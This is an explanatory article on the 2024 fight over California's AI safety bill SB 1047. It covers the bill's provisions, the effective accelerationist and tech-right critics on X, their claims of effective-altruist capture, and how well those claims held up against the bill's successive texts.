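# Accelerationist and tech-right opposition on X to California's AI safety bill SB 1047

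## What was SB 1047, and who were its accelerationist opponents?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

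Some of SB 1047's loudest opponents on X (formerly Twitter) belonged to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began there in 2022. Its members want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible, and oppose regulating it. These opponents, along with a looser circle of investors and writers, called the bill the work of effective altruists and "doomers". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it funds work on catastrophic risk from AI. "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

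### The bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with three sponsors, California's term for outside groups that promote a bill. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from his office, named them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose part in drafting the bill critics later often attacked. In the release, Wiener's office promised that the duties would fall on a handful of very large developers and that startups would get no new obligations. Wiener was still making that case in August, when he told Fortune (2024) that the bill was "common-sense, light-touch" and that California was filling a gap left by Congress.

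The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. After months of complaints from industry, Wiener agreed to large amendments on 15 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the printed versions to 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, though Wiener's office announced the result that day as 49–15, a figure that still circulates. The Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

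The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation, so cheaper computing alone could not have brought small developers under the bill.

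Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

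The bill counted only severe harms as critical harm: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; crimes on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight; and harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

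The bill held developers to a standard of "reasonable care", a phrase from negligence law. A developer had to take the precautions that a careful developer would take, but did not have to guarantee that nobody would ever do harm with its model. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how both compared with those of its peers. However, the bill banned release outright if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

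Under the bill, a developer tested its own model and did not need a licence. It had to send the Attorney General its first statement of compliance within 30 days after release and report any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor each year. Developers and their contractors could not silence or punish an employee who took a safety concern to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalty was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before any damages.

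### Effective accelerationism before the bill

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) and its case against regulating AI predate SB 1047. Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis in early 2024, traces the movement to the pandemic. A few engineers, many of them employees of large technology companies, met late at night in Twitter's audio rooms under pseudonyms and complained that their employers were too timid. In May 2022 four of them, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, put out a newsletter announcing e/acc. Beff Jezos later conceded that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

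On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos, against his will, as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice comparison by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification. Verdon was running Extropic, a startup designing chips for AI, which announced $14.1 million of seed funding that month. The movement's best-known figure had a commercial stake in the speed of AI development, as did most of the investors who took up his slogan.

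The doctrine borrows from thermodynamics. In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by a flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and dissipate more of that energy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency and conclude that people should help it along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

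Jezos and bayeslord make a separate argument about regulation, which mattered more in 2024. It rests on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their summary, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that regulation slows improvement because it narrows the range of things people try. They also argue that regulators will usually steer the economy badly, because it is too chaotic to predict and their models of it are crude. They say their dislike of over-regulation sets them apart from what they call the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks.

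The second half of this is a respectable argument about the limits of planning, and it does not depend on the physics. The first half does not explain why we should want something just because the universe tends toward it. A reader made this point under the post by imagining a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will feed the soil. Fisher's theorem does not help either, since it describes how fast selection works, not whether what gets selected is good for anyone. For the history of SB 1047, though, the argument's generality matters more than its soundness. It counts equally against any rule for any new technology, so someone who held it in 2022 could conclude that a bill written in 2024 was a mistake without reading it.

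The name e/acc is a jab at effective altruism, and the two movements disagree mainly about AI risk. They also disagree about money. Mother Jones quotes @BasedBeffJezos as writing that "giving money to charity is a waste" and that investing in startups is better. Effective altruists had supported research on AI risk for years, as a niche concern. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of "the risk of extinction from AI", signed by the heads of the leading labs. Asparouhova argues that e/acc was above all a reaction to technologists worrying publicly like this about their own work. E/acc posters therefore already knew of the Center for AI Safety when it became a sponsor of SB 1047 nine months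 later.

In 2023, the online culture publication Studio Dirt was already listing the labels used in this dispute: "doomers", "decels" and "safetycels". "Decel", short for decelerationist, is a hostile term for anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI, including many people who do not expect it to cause extinction. The founders of e/acc sometimes took more careful positions than their slogans suggested. Bayeslord, for example, insisted that e/acc did not oppose work on making AI reliable and wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

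The e/acc movement gained wealthy, prominent supporters in 2023. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their online profiles. That October, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that invoked the movement and declared, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* criticized it harshly. By Andreessen's reasoning, a safety law that delayed AI would lead to deaths as well as burden businesses.

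### Sorting the opponents

Verdon and bayeslord are clearly accelerationists, since they wrote the doctrine. Andreessen and Tan are harder to place, because people can put "e/acc" in their profiles without accepting the doctrine's claims about thermodynamics. When the writer behind the blog Xenogothic criticised the movement in December 2023, Tan replied that "technological optimism is at the core of e/acc" and that the movement was nonpartisan, according to Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). That is a much more modest position than the hope in the *Notes* that intelligence will leave biological bodies behind. The two investors are best read as opposing SB 1047 as people who fund AI startups and liked the movement's optimism.

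Alliance for the Future, a new Washington nonprofit legally allowed to lobby, also opposed SB 1047. The technology trade association Chamber of Progress names it among the bill's opponents, alongside a16z, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The group's chairman was Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and founder of an AI startup, and its first executive director was Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who wrote a newsletter on AI. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* also lists Verdon as a board member, which would make the group a direct offshoot of e/acc. But that list is undated and already describes Chau as a former director, so it does not establish that Verdon had joined by the time of the fight over the bill.

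In its early 2024 manifesto, Alliance for the Future set out to oppose "escalating panic" about AI. It also opposed new agencies and licensing schemes, which it called regulatory capture, meaning regulation bent to serve established companies that want to lock out competitors. It wanted the law to ban harmful acts and leave the technology alone. It argued that if someone commits fraud with a program written in C++, the courts punish the fraudster, not the inventors of the language.

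This argument is better than the thermodynamic one, and it identifies a real disagreement. SB 1047 did hold developers responsible for failing to take care, even when someone else caused the harm. Supporters of the bill could answer that C++ doesn't give anyone precise instructions for attacking a power grid, and that punishing the culprit afterwards is a poor remedy for mass casualties. Whether readers agree with the group will depend largely on whether they expect AI models to become that dangerous.

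Mike Solana's media company, Pirate Wires, is close to the e/acc movement but is not one of its outlets. Alliance for the Future's manifesto relies on Pirate Wires' reporting about the politics of Google's Gemini model, and Pirate Wires' readers overlapped heavily with e/acc's audience on X.

Many of the bill's most influential critics were not accelerationists. They included Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, AI researchers associated with Stanford; Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta; Jeremy Howard, a researcher and teacher known for his free machine learning courses; and Dean Ball, a policy writer. Ng wanted narrower regulation, such as rules against deepfake pornography and requirements to watermark AI-generated material. Anyone who applied the *Notes* consistently would have to reject those measures too.

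Such critics worried most often about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The bill's opponents usually called these models "open source". This worry does not depend on a view about effective altruism. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla asked Newsom to consider the harm to the people who build on open models and to pursue "alternatives that address concrete AI risks". A group of policy organisations conceded in the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

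Howard opposed the bill, but Eric Ries, his co-founder at the research company Answer.AI, endorsed it in Wiener's first press release.

### Who belonged to the tech right?

"Tech right" was a newer label than e/acc. In 2024 it meant investors, founders and writers in technology who were moving toward deregulation and the Republican Party. It fits Andreessen, who endorsed Donald Trump that July. It fits Chau reasonably well, since the manifesto published in his newsletter appeals directly to conservatives, quotes the investor Peter Thiel and attacks the Biden administration's order on AI. Metzger backed the same programme as chairman, but that alone does not show which party he supported. The label fits Solana because of the circles he moved in, as he also worked at Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund.

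Tan does not fit, since he called himself "a moderate Democrat and centrist" in the exchange with Xenogothic and focused his political energy on San Francisco city politics. Verdon's position in 2024 is uncertain. Asparouhova reports an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon himself said that a war between acceleration and degrowth had replaced the old one between left and right. His posts had turned openly against the Democratic Party by November 2026, but that is weak evidence of where he stood two years earlier. Still, the movement had friends on the right from early on. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a Republican donor, had Verdon on his podcast for an episode titled *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* and introduced e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

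The label "tech right" is a poor guide to who opposed SB 1047. Nine Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who endorsed Trump the same week as Andreessen, supported it.

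## Why did they call the bill effective-altruist capture, and was it?

SB 1047 drew little notice on X for almost three months. Then, in late April 2024, "a spate of strong objections to it exploded across Twitter and Substack", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* An apparently false rumour that the legislature had fast-tracked the bill contributed to the reaction. Many of the early complaints were practical, but some critics also argued that effective altruists had written the bill and that it would give a private movement control over AI. Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future warned that California risked "becoming captured to an extreme ideology".

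The critics were largely right that a group with effective-altruist funding helped write SB 1047, but they had much less evidence about what that group stood to gain.

### The first week on X

Someone searched X for "sb 1047" and sorted the complaints posted between 28 April and 5 May under eleven headings. The tally puts the number of authors at 35, but it links to 38 posts from 34 accounts. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* appears to list the same document under the name "X/Twitter Response (37 Comments)". Context Fund's founder, Chris Lengerich, was campaigning against the bill, so an opponent probably compiled the tally.

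The largest group, eleven posts, said the bill would hurt open source and small developers or let large technology companies capture the rules. Five posts predicted trouble for developers, five predicted damage to California's economy, four said companies would leave the state, and one raised concerns about other regions. Seven more criticized the drafting, including one in which Kevin Bankston argued that the bill violated the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. Only five were about the bill's backers. Four of these accused them of cherry-picking evidence or presenting it in bad faith, and one called them poorly informed. None of the headings mentions effective altruism.

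By this count, practical complaints outnumbered attacks on the backers by about six to one. The count probably makes the week look calmer than it was. Its compiler opposed the bill and had reason to show the opposition at its most sober, and a post that insulted effective altruists while defending open source would appear only under open source. The tally also omits Verdon, bayeslord and Chau, who were among the loudest opponents, although several prominent accounts shared a thread in which Chau called the bill "the most brazen attempt to hurt startups and open source yet". Perry Metzger, the chairman of Alliance for the Future, appears three times, and the a16z partners Martin Casado and Anjney Midha appear once each.

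The attack on the backers' money began the same week. On 29 April Lengerich published Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, an open letter to Wiener in which he predicted an "SBF 2.0-style scandal" within six months. SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once the best-known donor to effective altruism. A jury had convicted him of fraud the previous November. Lengerich accused the sponsors of quoting support from people they had funded. As an alternative to the bill, he proposed legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models.

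Verdon, e/acc's best-known founder, left very little on record about the bill. Context Fund quotes him as saying "We cannot let this bill pass", but gives no date, and the original post has not been found. By mid-September 2024, he and 227 others had signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. In a message with his signature, he wrote that it would hurt "primarily small startups who would be paralyzed by the regulatory ambiguity". Neither statement mentions effective altruism or e/acc's physics. He may well have posted more on X, but there is no good basis for crediting him with the capture argument.

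### Slogans and memes

Metzger accused Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, of bad faith, along with everyone on LessWrong (a forum where many people who worry about AI post) and safety advocates in general. A reader who believed this would see no need to check what any of them said about the bill. Metzger also predicted that the AI industry "will be shut down in California if this passes".

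Chau wrote in his newsletter that summer that SB 1047 would "cede control to a regulatory agency of unelected decels". Nearly all civil servants are unelected. By calling these ones "decels", Chau stated as fact a prediction about who would get the jobs and what they would do with them. He also described the Center for AI Safety as "SBF-funded", which invites readers to hold Bankman-Fried's crime against the bill. But Bankman-Fried's fraud against his customers has no bearing on whether AI developers should test their models, however much money FTX gave the Center.

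Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post listing organisations that supported the bill and had ties to effective altruism. Sharon Goldman (2024) called the reply a "dismissive swipe" in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The joke contains no claim that anyone could rebut, and it only works on readers who already distrust effective altruists. Y Combinator took a different approach with legislators. Together with more than 130 startup founders, it signed a letter warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters, 2024).

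On 26 May, Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentauros AI, mockingly retitled the bill "the California AI Control and Centralization Bill". The official title was promotional too, and Jeffries replaced its phrase "Safe and Secure Innovation" with the purpose he suspected. Most of his long post is about Hendrycks, whom he found "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". Jeffries reasoned that since Hendrycks put the chance of AI killing everyone at 80 percent, Hendrycks must want to stop advanced AI, and his assurances about open source must be deliberate lies. He treated even Hendrycks's calm manner as a disguise, comparing him to Yoda posing as a harmless old man.

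Jeffries could fairly ask whether someone with Hendrycks's fears wants more than his bill provides. But if he counts a mild answer as proof of concealment, Hendrycks has no way to answer him. Jeffries also quoted the bill's clauses on shutdowns and fine-tuning, and that part of his case depends on the text rather than on anyone's character. He was not an orthodox accelerationist, and told Goldman that he would welcome a conversation about laws on autonomous weapons and voice-cloning scams.

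Few of the memes are documented in usable detail. Goldman mentions "snarky memes" without describing any. One whose wording survives is by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who wrote that "the burgeoning bureaucracy is the shoggoth on the face of America". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. People in AI had been drawing language models as shoggoths behind a smiling mask, to suggest that nobody knows what lies under a chatbot's polite manner. Jurvetson applied this image of AI's danger to the government.

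Supporters of the bill generalised about motives too. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would likely oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". That is a reasonable guess about anyone who held e/acc's founding doctrine, but a poor description of critics such as Andrew Ng, who asked for other AI laws.

### Dean Ball's case

The fullest version of the capture argument came from someone outside e/acc. In late August 2024, after Pelosi had opposed the bill and before the Assembly voted, Pirate Wires published *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball wanted to explain why Wiener, an ambitious San Francisco politician, would defy his city's most important industry. He never used the word "capture", but he made the case for it more carefully than anyone on X.

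Ball's argument starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Legislators felt they had to do something about AI, and almost all the groups with proposals ready drew their people and money from effective altruism. In Washington those groups soon had competition, because the Senate held forums with more than 150 participants of many views. Its AI working group then advised against rushing into heavy regulation. Ball says Sacramento held nothing similar. Wiener turned to the Center for AI Safety, which "drafted the bill in all but name". The Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main effective-altruist grant-maker. Ball says Wiener was receptive because he had worked with effective altruists on housing for years. The advocates also stood to gain, since people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it.

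The funding is the best-supported part of the capture claim. Pirate Wires had already reported a figure of about $10 million in July, and Goldman also described the Center as an Open Philanthropy grantee. But funding a research centre is different from paying for a bill, and Ball did not show that Open Philanthropy asked for SB 1047 or paid for its drafting.

There is also good evidence on the drafting, but "in all but name" goes beyond it. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center's Action Fund, said on a podcast in May, in remarks that Pirate Wires quoted at length, that Wiener published a statement of intent in 2023 and then asked the Action Fund and the other sponsors to help flesh it out. The sponsors gave technical advice, he said, "but ultimately Wiener and his staff made the final call". Calvin had an obvious interest in saying so, but other facts support him. The California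 Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that the bill also called for a public computing cluster. That idea came from another sponsor, a progressive economic group with no particular interest in extinction. Wiener also cut the bill back in August after complaints from industry, which he would have had less reason to do if he were merely fronting for the Center.

Supporters could also fairly say that none of this was hidden or unusual. Wiener had named his sponsors from the start. In Sacramento, interest groups sponsor bills and legislators "carry" them, so if sponsorship amounts to capture, much of California's law is captured. Ball himself notes that California YIMBY, a nonprofit in the "yes in my back yard" movement for building more homes, sponsored SB 10, a housing bill of Wiener's that Newsom signed in 2021.

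That reply doesn't answer the strongest complaint in Ball's essay, that legislators heard from too few rival experts early on. A routine practice can still give them a one-sided picture, even if no one has bad motives. By August, though, the rival experts had made themselves heard, and Wiener had amended the bill.

The housing connection is much weaker. Ball reports that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to YIMBY efforts, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored SB 10. He concludes that it is "not surprising" that Wiener shares effective altruists' views on AI. But the money went to housing groups, not to Wiener, and funding for one of a politician's causes is little evidence of how he came to support another. Open Philanthropy may have paid for work Wiener already believed in.

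Ball also named a second cause, the California legislature's idea of itself as "America's regulators-in-chief", which weakens his case for the first. He quoted a post in which Wiener said of net neutrality, "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." A senator who thinks that way could easily have wanted an AI law without years of cultivation by effective altruists. Wiener had also attended salons in San Francisco in 2023 where researchers, founders and activists discussed AI. He probably picked up some of his concern from people worried about catastrophic risk, but that would mean they persuaded him, not that they captured him.

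The prediction that safety advocates would staff the regulator best fits the spring version of SB 1047, which would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to issue guidance and charge developers fees. The August amendments removed it, as Fortune reported before the Assembly vote. Even Chau conceded in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", though he was mainly referring to criminal liability. The final text still kept a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, with power to approve changes to the thresholds, but it reserved seats for the AI industry and the open-source community as well as for a safety expert. Ball named nobody who was seeking a post, so his prediction was a guess about future appointments, which the amendments had made less likely to come true.

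### The Gray Swan dispute

Critics did find one person, Hendrycks, who might have made money from the bill. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling tools to test and secure AI models, which launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Pirate Wires responded with *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, a report by Brandon Gorrell (2024). One copy is dated 19 June, which cannot be right because the report describes testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July. Another copy (Pirate Wires, 2024) is dated 19 July, which fits the launch.

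Gorrell argued that the man whose organisation had helped draft the bill's audit requirement could profit from a market he had helped to create. He co-owned a company whose first products, Shade and Cygnet, looked well suited to firms that had to comply. If those tools became standard, he could also influence what counted as safe.

Hendrycks had already answered similar suggestions on X. He compared the bill's audits to those of the accounting firm PwC. An auditor, he said, would check whether a developer had done what it said it would, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no "intention" or "plan" to offer such audits. Gorrell replied that this missed the point, because an auditor needs data and a tool like Shade could supply it. He also noted that a statement about plans does not rule anything out. He was right on both counts, although Pirate Wires had to correct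 the first version of its report, which had said that the new state office could choose the auditors.

On the morning of 19 July an X user proposed a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post if enough users with differing views rate it helpful. The Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves the text, attached to what appears to be Pirate Wires' post about the report, but does not show whether X ever displayed it. The user complained that the piece "completely fails to mention the enormous conflict of interests" on the other side, and named Meta and a16z, but disputed nothing that Gorrell had reported about Hendrycks. The complaint was fair in that investors in AI companies had far more money at stake than Hendrycks did, as did Verdon, whose startup was designing AI chips, but Hendrycks still had a conflict of interest of his own.

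Six days later, on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on SB 1047, that its products "are not and will not be designed" to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and that it would never be a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Gorrell had found a real potential conflict of interest, and Hendrycks ended his part in it within a week. A developer could still have bought Gray Swan's tools to help write a safety protocol, but Hendrycks would no longer have profited as an owner. His willingness to give up his stake is some evidence that money was not his main reason for backing the bill. A month later, Ball still wrote that the startup "may well end up providing SB 1047 compliance services". He mentioned the planned divestment but not the company's promise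 to stay out of compliance auditing.

### Was it Big Tech instead?

Many of the bill's critics on X instead blamed OpenAI and the other large AI companies, which they thought SB 1047 would serve. Complying with a safety law costs money, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford lawyers and auditors that a startup cannot. A law that burdens every company can therefore protect the leading ones from competition. Goldman traces some of the suspicion to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI.

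Early drafts gave the theory some support. They covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as well as models that matched their performance with less. Chau took this as proof that the drafters wanted to regulate anyone "capable of competing with OpenAI". The drafters had a safety reason for the clause, since a model that is cheap to train can be just as dangerous as an expensive one. But the clause would also have taken away some of the advantage a newcomer gained by training a comparable model for less money. The final bill dropped it, and the cost threshold left most startups with no direct duties.

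The large companies then opposed the bill. Meta told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI came out against it in August. Their opposition is strong evidence that they had not sought SB 1047 to protect themselves from competitors. The bill could still have affected competition, because a company may fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs its smaller rivals more. Ball listed Big Tech among the bill's opponents and blamed effective altruists and an overreaching legislature instead.

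Chau tried to keep both theories by calling the safety movement's funders "big tech donors", naming Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskowitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, was lobbying against the bill that Moskowitz's grantee had helped write.

The bill's supporters, in turn, accused its opponents of serving Big Tech. Writing for the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, Sunny Gandhi (2024) attributed the claim that regulation would hurt innovation to the large companies, in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*. In September, Shivani Mitra, the chief executive of the startup Nous Research, told Newsom in the *Open Letter* that SB 1047 was "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Employees of Meta, Google and OpenAI had signed the same letter.

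## Would the bill have done what the posts said?

Legislators kept changing the wording of SB 1047 while people argued about it, so a post that described the bill accurately in May could be wrong by July. In a public letter on 20 May, Wiener (2024) complained about a "flurry of posts on social media", some of them thoughtful and others "inaccurate, and at times inflammatory".

The two sides then argued in longer letters. Y Combinator and its allied founders wrote to oppose the bill, and a16z criticised it publicly. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and a16z's chief legal officer replied on 2 August (a16z, 2024). In late September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four things opponents had got wrong: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, what perjury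 means, which models a developer had to be able to shut down, and which developers the bill covered.

Between 16 April and the end of August, the California Legislature rewrote every clause in dispute:

| | 16 April | 5 June | 20 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Unchanged | Unchanged |
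| Retraining that makes a copy someone else's responsibility | None, however extensive | More than 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| What the shutdown duty reached | Copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, except under open licences | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
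| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Statements under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Open-weight models

Y Combinator's letter warned that the shutdown and testing duties "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Dean Ball had written early on that the bill could effectively outlaw new open-source models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered, "There are zero existing open model weights models that this bans." In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball accepted part of the correction. He said that he should have specified new open-source foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt, and that his worry was about future models.

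The April text supports that worry more than Mowshowitz acknowledged. It treated a model as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had modified it. Before release, the developer had to put in place "reasonable safeguards" to stop anyone from causing a critical harm with the model or a derivative of it. A company can cut off a dangerous user if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. The developer of a very capable open model would therefore have struggled to comply, even though no clause banned open weights.

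The definition of a derivative model made this worse. It covered any copy, modified or not, and any combination with other software, and excluded only models trained "entirely independently". Suppose one company releases a covered model and another firm retrains it for $12 million. Under the spring text, the first company would remain responsible for precautions against the retrained model's misuse, even if the second firm did more training than the first. The second firm would have very few duties, because the main ones applied only to models that were not derivatives. Brookings, which defended the bill against most of its critics, counts this among the draft's real problems.

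Under the final text, the second firm takes over responsibility only if its $12 million, which exceeds the $10 million minimum, also buys at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is enough if 10^26 operations cost $40 million or less. If they cost $100 million, $12 million buys only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the first firm must still take reasonable care over the resulting model.

Even the people amending the bill doubted that a threshold of this kind could work. Under the bill, the first developer would be responsible for models retrained with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. In *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of this requirement, "It is not clear that this is possible." A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model learns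 from). OpenAI said its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 new examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A developer therefore had to anticipate changes far larger than those that can alter a model's behaviour. The committee responded by letting a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

The bill's final wording also left a gap on the other side. Read literally, it treated a copy of a covered model fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the original. This was probably a drafting error, and a court might have interpreted the bill to avoid it, but the gap included the most likely kind of tampering. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

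Brian Chau used the derivative clause for a different argument in his newsletter, From the New World. He imagined a model that writes a harmless introductory email, which a criminal then sends with a link to malware. He wrote that the developer could be liable because the model had been combined with malicious software. This was wrong even under the April text, which required a critical harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Chau's example doesn't meet that standard because criminals can write introductory emails themselves.

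The shutdown duty, or "kill switch", alarmed open-source developers more than anything else in the bill. Fei-Fei Li argued that it would end open-source AI, because developers can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said in July that the bill had never required them to do so, and that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession.

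Until August, it was unclear whether the bill required developers to be able to shut down copies of their models that they did not control. The April definition of a shutdown covered copies on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. The California Legislature's June text fixed this by naming developers and operators of computing clusters, and by exempting models released under a standard open licence. Two weeks later, an amendment removed the exemption and listed "a covered model", with no mention of control, next to derivatives "controlled by a developer". a16z concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was. Supporters could answer that an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the requirement applied to a downloaded copy only if the developer controlled it. The Assembly committee plainly intended that reading,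 since it told the open-source community to "rest easy". Brookings calls the question ambiguous, which seems right. The August amendments settled it by limiting the requirement to covered models controlled by a developer.

a16z was on weaker ground when it said that every model would need a kill switch, because nobody could know before training whether a model was covered. Developers choose how much computing power to buy, and the bill priced it at the start of training. a16z also feared that hackers would exploit the switch, but the committee had explained that developers could build it into the hardware that trained or ran the model.

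SB 1047 did not ban open-weight models, and the shutdown complaint was fair for some drafts but not the last. Any claim that the bill would have discouraged future open releases is a forecast. A jury might have found that publishing a dangerous model's weights broke the final bill's ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings adds that a jury might have reached the same result under ordinary negligence law, without the bill.

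### Prison for developers

The Y Combinator letter said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). Chau wrote that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used".

This claim was based on a real criminal provision. In the spring version of the bill, a developer that considered its model harmless could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the requirements, but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer without the exemption had to certify its compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury.

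However, Brookings explains that under California law, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener told the two firms. Under the April text, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

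Chau's best evidence was an estimate by the Senate Appropriations Committee. He quoted the committee as expecting counties to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on "increased incarceration costs relating to the expansion of felony perjury". The bill did extend perjury to new documents, and California must reimburse counties for some of the costs its laws impose, so the committee had reason to estimate the expense. But the figure only covers what it might cost to jail people who lied in those documents, so it doesn't support the claim that developers could go to jail for a bad prediction.

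Ball made the same mistake, though less confidently. He wrote that a developer who wrongly called a model safe "risks four years in jail", then asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false. He kept the claim about jail because he chose "to read and interpret the bill as written".

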